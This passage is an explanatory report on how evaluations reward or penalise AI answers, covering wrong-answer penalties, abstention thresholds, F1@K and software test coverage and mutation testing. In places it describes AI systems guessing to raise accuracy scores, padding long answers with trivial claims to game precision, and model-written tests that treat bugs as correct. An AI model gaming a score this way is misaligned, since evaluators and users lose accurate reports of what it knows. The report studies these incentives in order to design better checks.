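Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and telling the system about the penalty in advance. To find the right penalty, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

***p* − *L*(1 − *p*)**

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If the evaluator wants the system to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*, then *t* must equal *L*/(1 + *L*). Solving for *L* gives the penalty:

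***L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)**

A threshold of 50% therefore needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which does not match its formula.) The next table applies these penalties to the invented system.

| Questions answered | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
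| The most confident 40 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| The most confident 70 | 59 | 48 | 26 | −40 |
| All 100 | 65 | 30 | −40 | −250 |

With a penalty of 1, the system should answer 70 questions, because it has a 70% chance of being right on each question in the middle group. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only 40.

An evaluator can create the same incentive by giving *t* points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 version of the paper, uses this form because it is easier to understand. If declining earns 75% of the credit, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

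The formula also helps a reviewer who can either accept a claim or leave it undetermined. A reviewer who started at even odds should be 64% confident in the ten-check claim after six easy passes. Accepting it is worthwhile only if the harm from accepting a false claim is less than about 1.8 times the benefit of accepting a true one. If the claim had met the second pass rule, accepting it would be worthwhile as long as the harm was less than about 65 times the benefit.

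### Two models with similar accuracy

The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers did not mention a penalty in the questions.

| Result | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, among questions answered | 43% | 21% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. It would lose its lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 0.08 points. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score below zero, so a system that declined every question would beat them.

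The researchers then told both models to answer every question. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy in the first comparison because it declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

The paper also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered ordinary accuracy in all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer judged mainly on accuracy would have had a reason not to use it. When the questions stated how errors and declining would be scored, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested.

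Without the method, however, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough.

### Do models follow the stated rule?

A model may decline more often without adjusting to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

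Moon also checked whether the models' decisions were consistent, because a reader who saw only the 91% might conclude that the penalty had made the models more cautious. A model whose confidence in an answer stays the same should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. For one version, the decisions on up to 40% of the questions didn't fit any fixed level of confidence.

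These were small models, so the result may not apply to the larger ones in the 2026 paper, which did decline to answer more often as the threshold rose. It does show that evaluators should vary the threshold and measure the effect. Moon also tried estimating each model's chance of being right and applying the threshold outside the model. This guarantees that the model won't answer more questions as the threshold rises, but the estimates did not always work well on a different set of questions.

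Evaluators also have to decide whether to tell the system about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want them to state it, because otherwise a developer has to guess how many errors the evaluator will accept in exchange for more answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a model trained with one fixed penalty reaches only one point on that trade-off. But because ordinary users rarely say how confident they want a system to be, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applied a penalty of 4, which corresponds to 80% confidence, without telling the commercial products it tested. Withholding the penalty is a better test of how a product behaves as sold, but stating it works better for finding out whether a system can adjust.

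Evaluators also need to distinguish declining to answer from failing to respond. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a system had to reply with exactly "IDK" to decline, and empty or cut-off replies counted as errors. Without such a rule, crashes on hard questions would be counted as decisions not to answer.

### Short answers that are entirely true

Tasks that call for long answers give an AI system another way to avoid risk. An evaluator can score a biography written by the system by splitting it into separate factual claims and measuring precision, the share of those claims that reliable sources support. The system can get a perfect score by writing one or two safe sentences. It can also pad the answer with trivial facts, such as that the person was born and had parents.

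The F1@K score adds a demand for enough content. The evaluator chooses a number *K* of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Recall is the number of supported claims in the answer divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. F1@K then combines precision and recall:

**F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

If the answer has no supported claims, the score is zero. The table shows three answers with *K* set at 20.

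| Claims in the answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60 | 36 | 60% | 100% | 75% |

The two-claim answer ranks first by precision and last by F1@20. The long answer loses points for its 24 unsupported claims and gets no credit for supported claims beyond the first 20.

The score counts all claims equally, so 20 trivial facts would earn 100% with *K* at 20. To prevent that, the evaluator has to list the important facts in advance and check whether the answer includes them. There is also no single right value for *K*. If only five facts are known about someone, an honest answer can't score more than 40% with *K* at 20, and a system may score higher by adding guesses.

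### Requiring answers without rewarding guesses

The same conflict arises whenever an evaluator requires a minimum number of answers. A minimum rules out a useless system that makes no errors because it always declines, but it may also force a system to guess. If the invented system had to answer 80 of its 100 questions, it would have to add ten on which it has only a 20% chance of being right. On average, it would get two of them right and eight wrong, raising its risk from 16% to 24%.

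Separating the evaluator's duties from the system's removes part of the conflict. A coverage requirement should make the evaluator ask every question and record each result as right, wrong, declined or missing, but it doesn't have to make the system answer. To find out how many questions the system can answer correctly, the evaluator can still ask each one a second time and forbid declining, as in the comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

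If users need a certain number of answers, the evaluator can set a minimum number of right answers and a limit on risk. Suppose the invented system needs at least 55 right answers with a risk of no more than 20%. It can meet both by answering 70 questions. The evaluator should reject any system that can't meet both for that use. Guessing could still help a system reach the minimum, but each wrong guess would raise its risk toward the limit.

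These conditions should also apply to each important category separately. If all 30 questions the invented system declines are about doses for children, it has answered 70% of the test but none of the questions that matter to a pediatrician.

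## Do coverage requirements find the errors they are meant to find?

A coverage requirement exposes cases that nobody checked, but meeting it is much weaker evidence that the checks would catch an error. Researchers have studied this longest in software, where coverage usually means the share of a program's code that its tests run. A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so a program with 100% coverage can still be wrong.

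### More coverage or just more tests?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well coverage predicts whether tests find faults. They made 31,000 test suites for five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines of code by drawing random subsets of the developers' own tests. They recorded how much of the program each suite ran and how many planted faults, called mutants, it caught.

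Inozemtseva and Holmes found that test suites with more coverage generally caught more mutants (faults deliberately added to the code), but these suites also tended to contain more tests. When they compared suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection dropped in every program, typically to a low or moderate level.

The study used Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 if the suite with more coverage always catches more mutants and 0 if coverage makes no difference. If there are no ties, the chance that the suite with more coverage is the better one is (1 + τ)/2. For Apache POI, a program that handles Microsoft documents, comparing only suites of equal size lowered τ from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so this chance fell from 97% to between 73% and 93%. For Joda Time, which handles dates, τ fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, so coverage would identify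 the better of two equally large suites only about half the time.

Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, but that developers should not aim for a fixed level of coverage. Their result is a stronger argument against using coverage to choose between test suites of equal size than against requiring a level of coverage. A developer who has to raise coverage from 50% to 80% will usually write more tests, and the larger suite will probably catch more faults. Requiring a certain number of tests might have the same effect, but developers could meet that requirement by testing the same easy code repeatedly.

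Inozemtseva and Holmes also found that stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones. They suggested that the strictest aviation rule, which requires tests of every condition within a decision, may add expense without adding quality. Their data are weak evidence for this, because even the developers' full test suites reached at most 70% on the strictest measure in the study, whereas the aviation rule requires 100%. Some older studies found a benefit only at very high coverage, and Inozemtseva and Holmes accept that they could have missed such an effect. They doubt it would help most developers, who rarely reach such levels, but aircraft engineers are required to reach them.

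### What is coverage for?

People use coverage to decide when to stop testing, which of two suites is better and which tests to add. *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) points out that answering these questions directly would require a list of every fault in the program, and nobody with such a list would need to test. Coverage is useful because developers can measure it even when every test passes.

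Coverage can be useful even if it predicts faults imperfectly. Groce and colleagues state the Strong Coverage Hypothesis: across realistic programs, test suites and faults, coverage correlates at least moderately with fault detection, and something simpler, such as the number of tests, doesn't explain the correlation. A Kendall's τ of 0.30 would be enough. Of two suites, the one with more coverage would then be about twice as likely to detect more faults as to detect fewer.

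Properly testing whether coverage predicts how many faults a test suite finds would require many programs, many kinds of test suite and large numbers of real faults. Groce and colleagues complain that most recent studies, including some of their own, instead counted mutants, which are small faults inserted on purpose. For example, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) found that the share of statements run was the best predictor of mutants caught. But mutation tools spread mutants evenly through a program, so a measure based on the number of lines run will naturally rise with the number of mutants caught. Real faults may be distributed quite differently.

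Combining two sets of studies doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the ordinary correlation is 0.7 between coverage and mutants caught, and also 0.7 between mutants caught and real faults caught. The correlation between coverage and real faults caught could still be anywhere from slightly below zero to 1.

Research on real faults has been somewhat more encouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes a study by Kochhar and colleagues of the development history of two large systems. Coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one system and strongly in the other, but Groce and colleagues ask for far more than two systems.

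How tests check their results also matters. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between test effectiveness and the number of assertions, the statements that compare a result with its expected value. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) cites advice that developers strengthen the comparisons in their tests as well as their coverage.

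Language models complicate this further because they usually write tests from the code they are supposed to test. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. Some coverage measures helped show which models' tests were better at catching the real bugs when the models worked from the corrected code, but coverage was unreliable when they worked from the buggy code. Unlike Inozemtseva and Holmes, Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that the number of tests explained the correlations.

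A model that writes tests from buggy code may take the bug for intended behaviour. Suppose a shop promises a 10% discount but its program gives 8%. A test that expects 8% runs the faulty line, checks the result and passes. More coverage of this kind would only confirm what the program already does.

### Tests that run code without checking it

A test catches a wrong result only if it runs the faulty line, the fault changes something the test examines, and the test compares that with the right answer. Ordinary coverage measures only whether the test runs the line.

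Schuler and Zeller proposed a stricter measure called checked coverage, which counts only the statements that affected a value checked by an assertion. It finds them by working backwards from each assertion. In their opening example, as Jeon describes it, the tests run 83% of the statements, but checked coverage is 0% because no assertion checks a computed result. Those tests might fail if the code crashed, but they would pass whatever result it computed.

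The same gap appears in tests of configuration settings. Jeon cites work by Sun and colleagues in which the tests used all the sampled settings. Of the faulty settings that the tests missed, 61.3% went undetected because nothing exposed the setting's effect.

Checked coverage can still overstate how thoroughly tests check the code. An assertion that an invoice total is positive would accept almost any wrong total, yet every statement that helped calculate the total counts as checked because the assertion depends on it.

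### Could a stricter claim have passed too?

Vacuity detection looks for the same problem by changing the specification, which states what a system should do. If part of the specification can be made much harder to satisfy and the system still passes, that part did not affect the result.

Ball and Kupferman show in *Vacuity in Testing* how to detect the kind of vacuous pass described earlier, in which a system that must answer every request never receives one. They replace the required answer with something that can never happen. Only a system that receives no requests can meet the new specification, so if the system still passes, the original pass was vacuous.

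Beer and colleagues, who introduced a formal treatment of vacuity, reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first ran formal verification on a new hardware design. They also reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or its environment. The figure comes from the team's own experience, not a controlled study, but it suggests that early passes are worth rechecking.

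Ball and Kupferman extended the method to testing. If part of the specification makes no difference for any possible input, engineers should re-examine the system and the specification. If it makes no difference in the chosen tests but would for other inputs, they may just need more tests.

Requiring tests to cover each part of a program's specification can reveal gaps that code coverage misses. Suppose a sorting program wrongly drops repeated numbers, and none of its tests contains a repeat. The tests may run every line of the program without checking the requirement that repeated numbers stay in the list. A test of that requirement, such as sorting 3, 1, 3, would expose the fault.

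Vacuity detection would not have fixed Jeon's release gate, which passed builds after some of its checks had crashed. The standard methods assume that every test produces a result and that somebody has stated the claim separately from the code that checks it, and neither was true of the gate.

Tomb and Joshi use a related method on programs, written in a language called Dafny, that a computer has proved correct. In one example, a search function is specified to return a position strictly between two limits, but the program calls it with the limits 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Dafny's ordinary verification can prove, without giving a warning, that a list containing only 42 and 43 has 45 at the returned position.

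Their tool gets a list of the facts used in a proof from the software that found it. If the proof didn't use the statement it was supposed to establish, it must have rested on a contradiction, and the tool issues a warning. The tool can also identify unnecessary assumptions, as well as code that the specification doesn't constrain.

Tomb and Joshi tried the tool on four collections of Dafny code and got about 700 warnings. About three quarters concerned redundant assumptions or assertions, which are usually harmless. But 69 warnings in one project came from an inconsistency in Dafny's own background rules, which the developers have since fixed. The tool can still miss gaps, because its list of facts may include some that the proof didn't need.

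### Rules that never apply

A rule meant to stop bad requests can also look safe because it never blocks anything. Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, examined rules that make a computer system refuse certain requests, whatever its other components recommend. They considered a rule sound if it never blocks a request that the full access policy allows.

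Three Claude models wrote 113 such rules from plain-language descriptions of five public policies. Twelve didn't apply to any request, so they were sound. One of the twelve concerned "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered.

A system with no rules would also have a perfect soundness record. On one policy, Sarghaleh and Hazrati found that unchecked rules written by the models and by an author would have blocked 16% to 70% of legitimate requests. Removing the unsound rules reduced this to zero, but the remaining rules covered at most 3% of the requests that the policy forbids. The paper therefore recommends reporting coverage alongside soundness. Requiring each rule to apply to at least one request would catch the twelve empty rules, but a rule that applies to one request out of thousands would still pass.

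### Planting errors to test the tests

Mutation testing directly measures whether tests detect deliberately planted errors. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and its program uses the condition "total ≥ 50". Two tests, for orders of $80 and $20, run the whole condition and produce both outcomes, so statement and decision coverage are 100%. The table shows whether these tests detect each of five errors that a tester plants one at a time.

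| Condition with a planted error | $80 order | $20 order | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| total > 50 | Free | Not free | No |
| total ≥ 51 | Free | Not free | No |
| total ≤ 50 | Not free | Free | Yes |
| total = 50 | Not free | Not free | Yes |
| Always free | Free | Free | Yes |

The tests catch three of the five errors, so their mutation score is 60%. With either of the missed errors, the code would charge for delivery on an order of exactly $50. Adding a test for that amount raises the score to 100%, although coverage was already 100%.

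Some planted changes aren't errors. If all prices are in whole dollars, "total > 49" means the same as "total ≥ 50", so no test can tell them apart. Testers should leave such "equivalent" mutants out of the score, but identifying them by hand takes a long time.

Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent. For Apache POI, this removed 9,630 of 27,565 mutants and raised the full suite's score from 65% to 100%. They acknowledge that the assumption overestimates the number of equivalent mutants. It may not have affected their correlations much, because they were comparing suites with one another, but the 100% score is not evidence that the full suite was good.

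A mutation score is also only as informative as the planted errors are realistic. The usual defence is that programmers write nearly correct programs, and that tests that catch small errors will usually catch larger ones too. Groce and colleagues found the evidence for both ideas interesting but not fully convincing. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied the question in five programs in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* Groce and colleagues called the work a good beginning, but said it mainly showed that suites that catch more real faults also catch more mutants. Someone relying on a mutation score needs to know whether suites that catch more mutants also catch more real faults.

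Later evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite research by Papadakis and colleagues, who found that the correlation between mutation scores and real bugs caught largely disappeared after controlling for test suite size. In Zhao and colleagues' own study, mutation scores were informative when the models had worked from correct code. They couldn't use the scores for the buggy code, because the method requires tests that pass on the original program, which excludes tests that expose the bug.

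When a mutant (a copy of the program with a planted error) behaves differently from the original but still passes the tests, we know the tests would miss that error. In the SWE-ABS study of AI-written code, planted errors also exposed wrong patches that coverage alone had missed. A high mutation score means the tests caught most of the planted errors, but it is much weaker evidence that they would catch real ones, which may be of kinds that nobody planted.

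### What the repaired release gate still missed

Jeon's repaired release gate checked that every check had run, but not that the detectors worked. Separate work later showed that one detector triggered by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points, because of a rounding quirk in an unrelated snapshot.

If that detector had stopped triggering, all eight consistency checks would still have run and passed, and the gate would have reported nothing. To fix this, the gate would have to specify which detectors should trigger in each case and which should stay silent. A narrow pass can still be correct, but reporting the margin beside the verdict would have shown that this detector needed attention.

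The same system had a second problem that better coverage did not solve. Some of its routines decided whether a repair had worked by reading stored sensor values that the system itself had generated. Jeon had recommended labelling each row of data by its origin, so that the routines couldn't treat the system's own output as an observation.

*Empty Intersection* (Jeon, 2026) tested this recommendation on 194,620 rows. The original three labels covered 36.1% of them, and adding a fourth raised this to 98.4%. The extra coverage did not change either of the two decisions that Jeon examined, because they depended on only 32 rows, none of which was among the 121,296 that the new label covered.

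Those 32 rows already had labels, so coverage of the relevant data had been 100% from the start. But no row in either table, including those 32, was a real observation. When Jeon made the routines accept only observations, both verdicts changed from "pass" to "undetermined". That was an improvement, since the system had no evidence that the repairs had worked.

Another fault in one of the decisions was that it used only the eight rows with the latest timestamps, when the first row it was supposed to examine was 69,789th in that order. No label could fix this, so anyone who sets a coverage requirement for data should find out which data the decision actually uses and measure coverage in that data.

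### Meeting the target without finding errors

People who have to reach a coverage target can often do so without improving their tests. A developer can write tests that call every function and check nothing. If the rule requires checked coverage, the developer can add assertions that almost any result would satisfy.

Mutation scores are harder to raise this way, but a developer can still raise them by copying the program's current output into the tests as the expected output. Those tests will catch most planted errors, because most planted errors change the output, but they will also treat every existing bug as correct behaviour.

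People can also raise coverage by shrinking the list of things to cover, for example by excluding code that is hard to test. In the repaired release gate, deleting a check presumably lowers the expected number of checks. The gate could then report full coverage of the shorter list, and readers would notice only if they compared the new number with the earlier one.

A requirement can also miss errors when nobody is trying to cheat. For example, the tool that searched Jeon's own files for identifying details used a list of forbidden words, and the list itself gave away what Jeon was trying to hide. Jeon removed the list from the current version, but an earlier version, already uploaded, still contained it. The tool checked only new changes, so it kept reporting success.

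Giving more weight to important gaps may reduce the temptation to cover whatever is easiest. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* describes Productive Coverage, a tool that does not treat all uncovered code as equally important. Developers who used it in four programming languages responded very positively, and their tests and code reviews measurably improved.

### When is another check worth its cost?

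Stricter coverage can require more tests and more computing time. Two tests may be enough to cover both outcomes of a decision with ten yes-or-no conditions, but those conditions have 1,024 possible combinations. Tomb and Joshi's tool increased the average time per proof by 20% to 73%, depending on the project, mainly because of a few very hard proofs. The median changed by between −4% and 6%. The extra work can also make proofs fail. It raised the number of failures from 18 to 85 when Tomb and Joshi repeated one project's proofs with small random variations.

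A thin check is reasonable when a better one would cost more than the loss it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a reviewer will accept a claim unless it fails one more check. The most that the check is worth is:

**Value of the check = *q* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *q*) × *a* × *B***

Here *q* is the probability that the claim is unsound, *d* is the probability that the check would expose an unsound claim, and *L* is the loss from accepting one. The second half of the formula accounts for false alarms, where *a* is the probability that a sound claim fails the check and *B* is the benefit lost by rejecting a sound claim.

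A reviewer who started at even odds on the invented ten-check claim would put the probability that it is unsound at 36% after it passed six easy checks. A hard check exposes 80% of unsound claims and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. If accepting an unsound claim loses $10,000 and accepting a sound one gains $10,000, the hard check is worth 0.36 × 0.80 × $10,000 minus 0.64 × 0.05 × $10,000, or about $2,570. A seventh easy check would be worth only about $300.

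| Hard checks passed so far | Probability that the claim is unsound | Value of one more hard check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | $2,570 |
| 1 | 11% | $400 |
| 2 | 2% | $0 |

The third hard check has no value by itself because its result wouldn't change the decision. If the claim passed two hard checks and failed the third, it would still have a 71% chance of being sound, and the reviewer should accept it. The last two checks together would be worth about $130, since failing both would be a good reason to reject the claim.

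The cost of a check includes any loss from delay. If the second hard check costs $300 and delays a useful product by a week, losing another $200, the total of $500 is more than the check is worth.

Whether six easy passes are enough also depends on the stakes. If accepting a sound claim would gain $100 and accepting an unsound one would lose $100, the first hard check would be worth about $26, so a reviewer could reasonably skip a $50 check and accept the claim on its six easy passes. If accepting a sound claim would still gain $10,000 but accepting an unsound one would lose $100,000, the reviewer shouldn't accept the claim until it had passed two hard checks.

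These figures assume that the reviewer knows how often the check exposes unsound claims. If half of the unsound claims have a flaw that the check can't detect, as in the earlier variation on this example, the first hard check is worth about $1,210 instead of $2,570. People usually have to estimate this rate, and one way is to plant errors.

Many omitted checks would take almost no time to run. Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested 55 access rules against every possible request in about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop. Checking a random sample of 1,000 requests would have saved almost no time, and it would have had about a 50% chance of missing a fault that affected 400 of 600,000 requests.

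Jeon likewise found that seven of the nine mistakes in the release gate paper would each have been exposed by a single query, command or comparison. But Jeon made that count already knowing what had gone wrong in each case. Someone who doesn't know where the error is may have to choose among hundreds of easy checks, and running all of them could take a lot of work.
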